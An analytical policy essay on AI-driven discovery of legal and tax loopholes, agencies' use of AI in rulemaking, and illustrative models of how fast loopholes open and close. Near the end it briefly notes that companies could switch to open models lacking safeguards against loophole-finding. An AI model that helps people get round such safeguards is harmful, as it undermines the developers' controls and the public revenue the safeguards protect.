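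So far, researchers have done most of the testing of laws for loopholes with AI, and they have tested laws already in force. The Shelter Check team has shared all 36 strategies with researchers at the IRS, and Ringe and Folkerts searched existing German regulations. No legislature appears to routinely check its bills this way.

One obstacle is the number of weak results. TaxProf Blog's *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2026) reports that the team later concluded that the apparently new strategy from OpenAI's o1-preview would probably lose in court and that taxpayers would likely have to report it, though the team still called it a "wake-up call". A legislature would have to decide which of many such results deserved a change to the bill. If a tool raised 200 warnings and each took a committee lawyer two hours to check, one lawyer would need ten weeks.

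Congress often doesn't have ten weeks. It passed the 2017 tax act about seven weeks after the bill was introduced, and senators voted on a version of nearly 500 pages with some changes handwritten in the margins. Every late change can interact with the rest of the tax code, so Congress would have to repeat the search on the final text and leave time to act on the results. Advisers can start the same search as soon as a bill is public and, unlike Congress, can continue it after the bill passes.

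A harder obstacle is that legislators put some loopholes in on purpose. The tool would probably list carried interest near the top, but Congress has known about it for decades. Lobbyists supplied other loopholes as narrow amendments and hoped nobody would notice. Privately warning a bill's sponsor about a loophole won't help if the sponsor wanted it there.

Publishing the warnings before the vote would help more, because journalists and opponents could ask who benefits, and a sponsor could no longer claim to have missed the problem. But it would also give advisers a list of whatever the legislature failed to fix. The tool would therefore work best on honest mistakes, which everyone except the people exploiting them wants to remove.

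### Writing and repealing rules

US agencies now use AI at several stages of rulemaking. The most established use is sorting public comments. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has a tool that classifies each commenter as supporting a proposal, opposing it or neutral, according to SEJ. Contractors used to photocopy comments, cut them up and sort the pieces by hand, as the law professor Cary Coglianese recalled in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026).

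Agencies are also starting to use AI to write rules. The Transportation Department plans to produce drafts with Google's Gemini and wants to lead a wider federal effort, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*. SweetREX, a tool still in development in August 2025, could choose rules to repeal, draft the proposal, analyse the comments and write the final rule. The advocacy group Public Citizen notes that each agency would decide how much human review to apply.

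Much of this effort aims to remove rules rather than close gaps in them. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, proposed using a language model to rescind half of all federal regulations. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) points out that the administration was cutting the federal workforce at the same time, which leaves fewer people to check the model's output. When an agency's leaders want fewer rules, a company may find it easier to get a rule repealed than to look for a way around it.

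Former officials warn that courts may overturn rules made this way. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency must show a reasonable connection between the evidence and its decision, and the Supreme Court held in 1983 that this requirement applies to repealing rules as well as making them. Lauren McFerran of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the US trade union federation, told a panel that advanced AI is a "black box". A court may be unable to tell whether the agency reasoned its way to the decision.

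The warning is plausible but probably too broad. Courts mainly review the reasons an agency publishes, and they can't observe an official's thinking any more than a model's. If officials check a model's draft against the evidence and adopt its reasons as their own, how the model produced them may not matter. The legal risk is greater when nobody checks the model's work, for example if it cites a study that doesn't exist or discards a comment that raised a significant objection.

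Challengers may also struggle to prove that an agency used AI. The law professor Bridget Dooling writes that agencies don't acknowledge using it in specific rules and that AI-written text can pass undetected (Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026)). Under the "presumption of regularity", courts assume that officials did their jobs properly unless there is clear evidence that they didn't. There seems to be no public case yet of a court striking down a rule because AI wrote it.

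Lawsuits can reveal how officials used AI, however. A lawsuit over cancelled humanities grants revealed that in 2025, DOGE staff had asked ChatGPT to judge, in fewer than 120 characters per grant, whether the grants counted as diversity programs that they wanted to cut. When an agency proposes a rule, Ascher, a policy lawyer, suggests using the comment period to demand that the agency disclose how it used AI. The agency would probably have to give a reasoned reply to a comment that made a legal argument for disclosure. A company that disliked the rule could submit such a comment, then sue if the reply was poor.

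An agency may be unable to explain its AI model even if it wants to. A June 2026 post on Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, argues that agencies and courts need to know at least how a model was trained to judge whether improper factors influenced it. Agencies buy most AI systems under federal rules for commercial products, which are unsuitable for getting that information, according to the post.

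### How agencies and companies compare

Agencies find it harder than companies to hire people who can use AI well. The standard federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000 a year. A tax specialist who charges $1,000 an hour bills that much in about 200 hours, although the firm keeps part of it. The IRS is also under an indefinite hiring freeze, and the government as a whole can hire only one person for every four who leave. The IRS is relying on training its existing staff, which GAO thinks could close some but not all of the gaps.

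Buying AI is slow too. About 80 percent of the IRS's AI uses involve some contracting, and its procurement office lost more than 40 percent of its staff between May and June 2025. New contracts also need approval at the level of the Treasury Secretary. The IRS could renew the licences for a platform behind several of its AI tools for only six months at a time, and had to justify each renewal. The two units most involved with AI spent more than $58 million on it in fiscal year 2024, so money was not the only constraint.

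Tax authorities have a clear data advantage over companies. HMRC has combined its records into 97 million entries covering 54 taxes, benefits and duties. In 2025–26 it also received details of more than 11 million financial accounts from 104 jurisdictions. A company sees only its own books and whatever its rivals publish, so it can't tell how many others are using the same scheme. But it knows why it made each transaction, which the authority has to infer. Most other regulators have far less data, because the companies they oversee don't send them a detailed return every year.

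Public bodies also have to justify how they use a model. HMRC promises that trained caseworkers make every final decision and that the results are explainable. In 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the country's tax administration €2.75 million for unlawfully using the nationality of childcare benefit applicants, partly in a system that flagged risky applications. A company looking for a loophole doesn't have to explain to anyone how it found one, and its search can't lead to anyone being wrongly accused of fraud.

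This duty matters less when an agency uses AI to look for loopholes. A model can identify a gap in a regulation, a government lawyer can confirm it by reading the text, and the agency can justify closing it without relying on the model's reasoning. The same is true of screening a bill. Agencies therefore have more legal freedom to use AI to find loopholes than to choose whom to investigate, although most of the IRS's published AI uses are for purposes other than finding loopholes.

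Companies and agencies can often buy the same commercial models, but agencies' access is less secure. In early 2026 the Trump administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, after the company refused the Defense Department's demands about what its model Claude should be able to do. A federal court blocked the measures in March and struck them down in August as unlawful retaliation, according to Techdirt. Most companies could keep using Claude throughout. The Treasury's chief information officer wants the IRS to rely more on commercial AI that another agency has certified as secure. IRS staff may therefore have to wait for a new model that a company's tax department can use on the day of release.

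## Whether closing can keep up with finding

Governments could get faster at closing loopholes and still fall behind if companies' search for them speeds up more. Two simple models help show when that would happen. Their inputs are invented for illustration, since nobody has counted the loopholes in any large body of law.

### How many loopholes are open at once

In a steady state, where governments close as many loopholes each year as companies find, the number open at any time equals the number found per year multiplied by the average time each stays open. This is Little's law, from queueing theory. If companies find 20 loopholes a year and each stays open for five years on average, 100 are open at once.

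| Found per year | Average closing time | Open at once |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 years | 100 |
| 200 | 5 years | 1,000 |
| 200 | 6 months | 100 |
| 20 | 8 years | 160 |
| 200 | 8 years | 1,600 |

If AI led to loopholes being found ten times as fast, the number open would grow to 1,000 unless the average time to close one fell to six months. Of the cases with known dates, only the prepaid property tax loophole was closed that quickly. The formal steps for a US tax regulation alone take almost five months, which would leave officials about a month to notice the loophole, agree on a fix and write it.

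Governments would also have to close 200 loopholes a year instead of 20. The Treasury and the IRS issue about 25 final regulations a year on all tax subjects. One regulation can close several loopholes, and rulings and court decisions close others. But if the government could close only 50 a year, the backlog would grow by 150 every year, and loopholes would stay open longer and longer.

The number of open loopholes can be a poor guide to the damage. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 loopholes cost the government $500 million a year each and the other 980 cost $1 million each. Closing those 20 would remove 91 percent of the loss. A government that can tell which loopholes are expensive can therefore tolerate a large backlog. Identifying them is harder when the cost is spread over thousands of small firms that each claim little.

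### What lobbying adds

Lobbying affects how long loopholes take to close. Suppose the companies that profit from them stretch the average from five years to eight. At the old rate of finding, 60 more loopholes would be open at once, and at the higher rate, 600 more would be, for a total of 1,600. The effects of better search and better lobbying multiply, so a company that uses AI for both gains more than the combined gains from using it for each alone.

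A loophole also gives its users a reason to lobby. If it saves them $50 million a year, a campaign with a one-in-five chance of keeping it open for three more years is worth $30 million to them.

Nobody has shown that AI changes officials' minds, so whether it could add three years is unknown. There is a stronger case for a smaller delay. A comment with 200 AI-drafted objections could take one official 20 weeks to answer. If this delayed every patch by 20 weeks, the average closing time would rise from 5 years to about 5.4, and about 77 more loopholes would be open at the higher rate of finding. An agency with staff to spare could avoid much of the delay by dividing the objections among them.

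Lobbying does more damage when it keeps a loophole open indefinitely, as it has so far with carried interest. If 200 new loopholes appeared each year and one in ten never closed, the number of open loopholes would keep growing, and after 20 years it would include 400 permanent ones. Lobbyists can also create new loopholes through microlegislation.

### Whether the supply runs out

The calculation so far assumes that companies can keep finding loopholes at the same rate forever. Any one law has a limited number of them, and each patch removes one. But a patch also adds legal text, which can create new loopholes.

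Suppose a law starts with N loopholes and each patch opens r new ones on average. Patching the original N opens rN more, patching those opens r²N, and so on. The total is:

N + rN + r²N + … = N / (1 − r)

This holds if r is below 1; otherwise the total has no limit. Similarly, an outbreak of disease dies out when each case causes fewer than one new case on average.

With 50 loopholes at the start, an r of 0.5 gives 100 in total and an r of 0.9 gives 500. The time needed to close them differs even more. If companies find every new loophole immediately and each round of patching takes five years, getting below one open loophole takes 30 years at an r of 0.5 and 190 years at 0.9. With six-month rounds, it takes 3 years and 19 years, respectively.

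The two models fit together. Suppose legislatures keep passing laws that create 10 new loopholes a year, and r is 0.5. Once companies have found every loophole in the older law, they can find only 10 / (1 − 0.5), or 20, a year, however good their AI is. A tenfold rise in finding would therefore last only until AI had worked through the older law.

The surge could still last a long time. If the old law consisted of 20 statutes with 50 loopholes each, companies would eventually find 2,000, counting those that patches open. At 200 a year, 20 of them from new laws, that would take about 11 years.

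### How many loopholes a patch opens

Nobody has measured r for real law. Nicotine analogues and Nvidia's H20 chip each followed an earlier patch, so those patches opened or left at least one gap. But these cases are well known partly because people kept finding workarounds. No well-known workaround followed the IRS announcement on prepaid property tax, and many other patches probably held without anyone writing about them.

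The simulation by Liu and colleagues allows a rough estimate of r. Over 100 rounds, their model found 65 loopholes in the airline rules, for which the answer key listed ten real patches. If the original rules had ten gaps and the patches opened the other 55, r was about 0.85; if the original rules had 30, it was about 0.54. In the last round, 17 percent of the model's plans still passed the checks, so the search probably wasn't finished and r could be higher than either estimate.

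Later loopholes may be worth less than earlier ones, and the best scores in the simulation mostly came early. Suppose each patch opens 1.5 new loopholes, each worth half as much as the one it closed. The number of loopholes then grows without limit, but the total gain levels off at four times the value of the original ones. The effect on the treasury depends on r, the number of new loopholes per patch, multiplied by their relative value, which here gives 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. A government can therefore make progress even if new loopholes keep appearing.

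Exemptions are a common way for a patch to open a new gap. Gschossmann and Pfrang (2026), in *Do Substance Rules Have Substance?*, describe one kind as a central feature of modern international tax rules. It spares a company extra tax on a subsidiary in a low-tax country if the company can show that the subsidiary does real business there. A company whose subsidiary has only a mailing address there may hire enough people to qualify. Paying them makes the new arrangement worth less to the company than the old one.

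A rule that closes a loophole can also work on some companies and not others. Britain's worldwide debt cap limited the interest that a multinational could deduct in Britain, based on the debt of the whole group. According to research described by LSE, the cap raised the UK tax paid by British multinationals but not by foreign ones, which moved more of their debt and operations. The cap may therefore have put British companies at a disadvantage.

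Finally, r may rise as the law gets longer. Schneier points out that much of a tax code's complexity comes from interactions among its parts. A patch added to a law with 1,000 provisions can interact with each of them. If one interaction in 2,000 creates a loophole, r is 0.5 for that law and 1 for a law with 2,000 provisions. Replacing an old provision instead of adding one avoids most of this problem.

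### What regulators have on their side

Regulators' biggest advantage is that governments write the rules. A legislature can raise the penalty, put the burden of proof on the company or make a patch retroactive. No software company has comparable power over hackers. But constitutions limit these powers, and a legislature that can't agree on a patch may not agree on a tougher penalty either.

Governments can also require companies to get a licence before they act. This removes many loopholes at once because everything is forbidden until an official allows it. But e-cigarettes already needed the FDA's authorisation, and Puff Bar avoided that requirement through a gap in the definition of the products it covered. Licensing leaves companies fewer loopholes to find, but it makes any gap in the definition of what needs a licence much more valuable.

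Drafters can spend months on a law and test it privately before publishing it. In US rulemaking, however, companies can search the draft for gaps during the comment period and keep quiet about any they find, while objecting to the parts they dislike. Even if a law passes a check by the best model of 2027, companies can search it again with later models, so the government would have to keep repeating the check.

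A government might get the strongest models before companies do, but the United States has not secured much of a lead. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order of 2 June 2026, provides for a voluntary framework under which developers may give the federal government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Officials select the models for their hacking ability, and that part of the order does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models. An agreement that six AI companies signed in September is also voluntary and concerns internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

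Thirty days is a short lead when advisers can search a statute for years, and the access is meant for cybersecurity, not drafting laws. The June order also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches, but it contains nothing similar for flaws in the law.

AI might also make standards more predictable. A government could publish a model that estimates how a judge would rule, so that honest companies would know roughly what the law allows. But the estimates could be wrong. In the experiments, GPT-4o followed the precedent in a case where real judges gave the precedent less weight. The published model would also help companies look for loopholes, because they could test thousands of versions of a scheme and get immediate feedback on each, which tax planners have always lacked.

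### What companies have on their side

Companies can start using a new model without going through public procurement or explaining its results to anyone. *Will AI Hack Our Democracy?* (Schneier, 2023) places the AI that finds new tax loopholes "in the basement of a multinational financial corporation", but this is a guess, like Schneier's claim about investment banks. The obstacles that slow agencies down are much better documented than the supposed speed of companies.

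Private information gives companies a stronger advantage, because they can read every proposed rule while keeping their own plans from the regulator. Tax returns and disclosure rules offset some of this advantage, but the FDA, for example, can't look through annual returns to see which companies are about to change their chemistry.

Most of the delay in past cases came from officials not noticing the problem or not being willing to act, rather than from slow procedure. Procedure would matter more if AI sped up the search for loopholes. Officials with a list of 200 known loopholes would not need time to notice them, so drafting and comment periods would take up most of the remaining time. Courts could also slow down if thousands of firms each had a slightly different scheme, because judges might have to consider many of them separately.

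Companies have an advantage over the government because they need only one loophole that works, while the government has to close them all. In tax, this advantage is limited because a court that rejects a scheme can make the company pay what it saved, with interest. The advantage is greater outside tax, where a regulator that closes a loophole usually can't recover the profits made in the meantime.

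The biggest worry for regulators is the amount of law that nobody has tested. Many minor rules work mainly because paying a lawyer to find a gap in them costs more than obeying them. AI could remove that protection from all of these rules at about the same time. Ringe and Folkerts's search of German regulations suggests that such gaps are easy to find, although many are probably worth nothing to a company.

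Legislatures can't revise old law nearly as fast as companies can search it. If they thoroughly revised 2 percent of it each year, choosing at random, about 82 percent would be untouched after ten years. They could do much better by starting with the parts where companies have the most to gain, if they can identify those parts.

### Where law differs from software

Schneier expects defenders to gain in the long run, by analogy with software. A developer can search new code for flaws and fix them before release, but old code stays vulnerable, which makes the transition dangerous. The models give a similar result for law if r is below 1, with a surge of loopholes from old statutes and then a lower, steady rate. But Schneier adds that better search won't help if patches take years or if a loophole has become too entrenched for politicians to remove.

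Even in software, fixing flaws may not keep up with finding them. Schneier (2026), in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, doubts that AI will patch flaws as easily as it finds them, because a patch takes more testing and a better understanding of the whole system. *The Coming Hackastrophe* predicts a period of perhaps a few years when most software is easy to hack, because replacing weak programs takes time. Statutes often stay in force for decades, so the equivalent period for law could be much longer.

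Law has defences that software lacks. A computer carries out whatever instructions it receives, but a judge can reject a scheme that fits the wording of the statute, as the Supreme Court did with Evelyn Gregory's. Companies also usually sign their own tax returns and sell their products openly, while hackers hide. And a legal patch normally binds everyone as soon as it takes effect, whereas software customers often take months to install an update.

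Politicians can give up some of that last advantage, as Ireland did when it let companies already using the Double Irish continue for six more years. A software company would have no reason to let existing attackers keep using a known vulnerability.

The biggest difference in the other direction is that closing a legal loophole requires political consent. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier, Adkins and Evron, 2025) discusses how organisations may be able to write their own patches without the software company's approval. Nobody outside government can change a tax code, so a citizen who finds a loophole can only tell officials, who may leave it open because they like its effects or because its users are powerful.

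Legal patches are also harder to test than software patches. Engineers can try an update on a copy of the system before releasing it. Legislatures have no equivalent, so they may learn that a patch disrupts ordinary business only after the law takes effect. Some of the delay in closing a loophole is therefore useful, because it gives honest companies time to explain how the patch would affect them.

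### What the proposed reforms would change

Faster redrafting shortens the closing time. Agencies that enforce export controls can already change a rule before taking comments, and other regulators could have similar powers. But removing the five months of formal steps would cut an average closing time of five years only to about 4.6 years.

Rushed redrafting could also raise r, the average number of new loopholes each patch creates. Suppose new laws bring 10 loopholes a year, r is 0.5 and each patch takes five years. Companies then find 20 loopholes a year, and 100 are open at once. If faster redrafting halves the patching time but careless wording raises r to 0.75, companies find 40 a year and each stays open for two and a half years. There are still 100 open at once, and the law changes twice as often.

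Those extra changes make it harder for everyone else to plan. People affected by a rule lose the chance to object before it binds them, and power shifts from the legislature to unelected officials. An agency under pressure from industry could also use a fast procedure to weaken a rule. An expiry date would limit the damage. Temporary US tax regulations already lapse after three years, so officials must defend the rule in public or let it expire.

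Broader standards mainly lower r. A ban on anything "substantially similar" to nicotine, for example, would have left fewer gaps for analogues. Broader standards may also make loopholes harder to find, although Schneier argues that flexible norms are easier to hack than rigid rules because they are more open to interpretation. Both can be true, because a vague law gives a company more arguments to try but less confidence that any will win.

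Standards create uncertainty, even for honest companies. A small firm may give up a legal deal because it can't afford a lawyer's opinion on whether the deal is "reasonable". Broad wording also gives officials more discretion over whom to pursue. Both problems matter most when the penalty is prison, so standards suit civil rules better than criminal ones.

Specialist tribunals shorten one part of the closing time, the dispute between companies and officials. Judges who already knew the subject might have settled 3M's 19-year dispute sooner. Other companies would also learn earlier whether a scheme works. But a tribunal can't rule on a scheme nobody has noticed, and if it decides 80 cases a year while 100 arrive, its backlog grows even if its judges are experts.

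A tribunal that hears only one kind of case may also become too close to the agency or to the few law firms that appear before it. Limiting appeals would save time but take away a company's protection against a bad decision. Publishing the tribunal's reasons and allowing appeals to the ordinary courts on points of law would preserve most of that protection, though the hardest cases would take somewhat longer.

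Developers could try to slow the discovery of loopholes by training models to avoid them, but the early evidence is discouraging. When Liu and colleagues asked a model to judge the loopholes it had found, it flagged only 37 percent as exploitative. If a safeguard blocked that share of 200 discoveries a year, companies would still find 126, and they could switch to an open model without the safeguard. The researchers also tested several changes to training on three of the rule systems, and the most effective one reduced the share of historical patches that the model rediscovered from 70 to 57 percent.

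Testing a bill before it passes lowers N, the number of loopholes the law starts with. Liu and colleagues suggest using their method this way, but stress that experts still have to check the hypotheses it produces. Governments could also test each patch before adopting it, which would lower r. The table is for a law that would otherwise start with 50 loopholes and an r of 0.9, and a test that catches 60 percent of the loopholes in any bill or patch.

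| What the government tests | Loopholes at the start (N) | New loopholes per patch (r) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 0.9 | 500 |
| The original law | 20 | 0.9 | 200 |
| Every patch | 50 | 0.36 | 78 |
| Both | 20 | 0.36 | 31 |

When r is high, testing the patches does far more good than testing the original law. Patches are usually short, so they take less work to check, although someone still has to check how they interact with the surrounding law. A government hurrying to close a loophole is also most tempted to skip the test. The 60 percent figure is optimistic for now, because models have found a much smaller share of unfamiliar flaws than of famous ones.

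Testing sacrifices less certainty and fewer rights than the other reforms, because legislators can change the text before anyone has to obey it. But it raises concerns about accountability. A legislature that runs a secret draft through a commercial model may be showing it to a company the law will regulate, and members could come to treat a clean result as a reason not to read the bill. Governments can avoid the first problem by running an open model on their own computers.

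The same tests would work on old statutes, where most of the undiscovered loopholes probably are. But a legislature has to pass a new bill to close the loopholes it finds, and any companies already using them will lobby against the bill.
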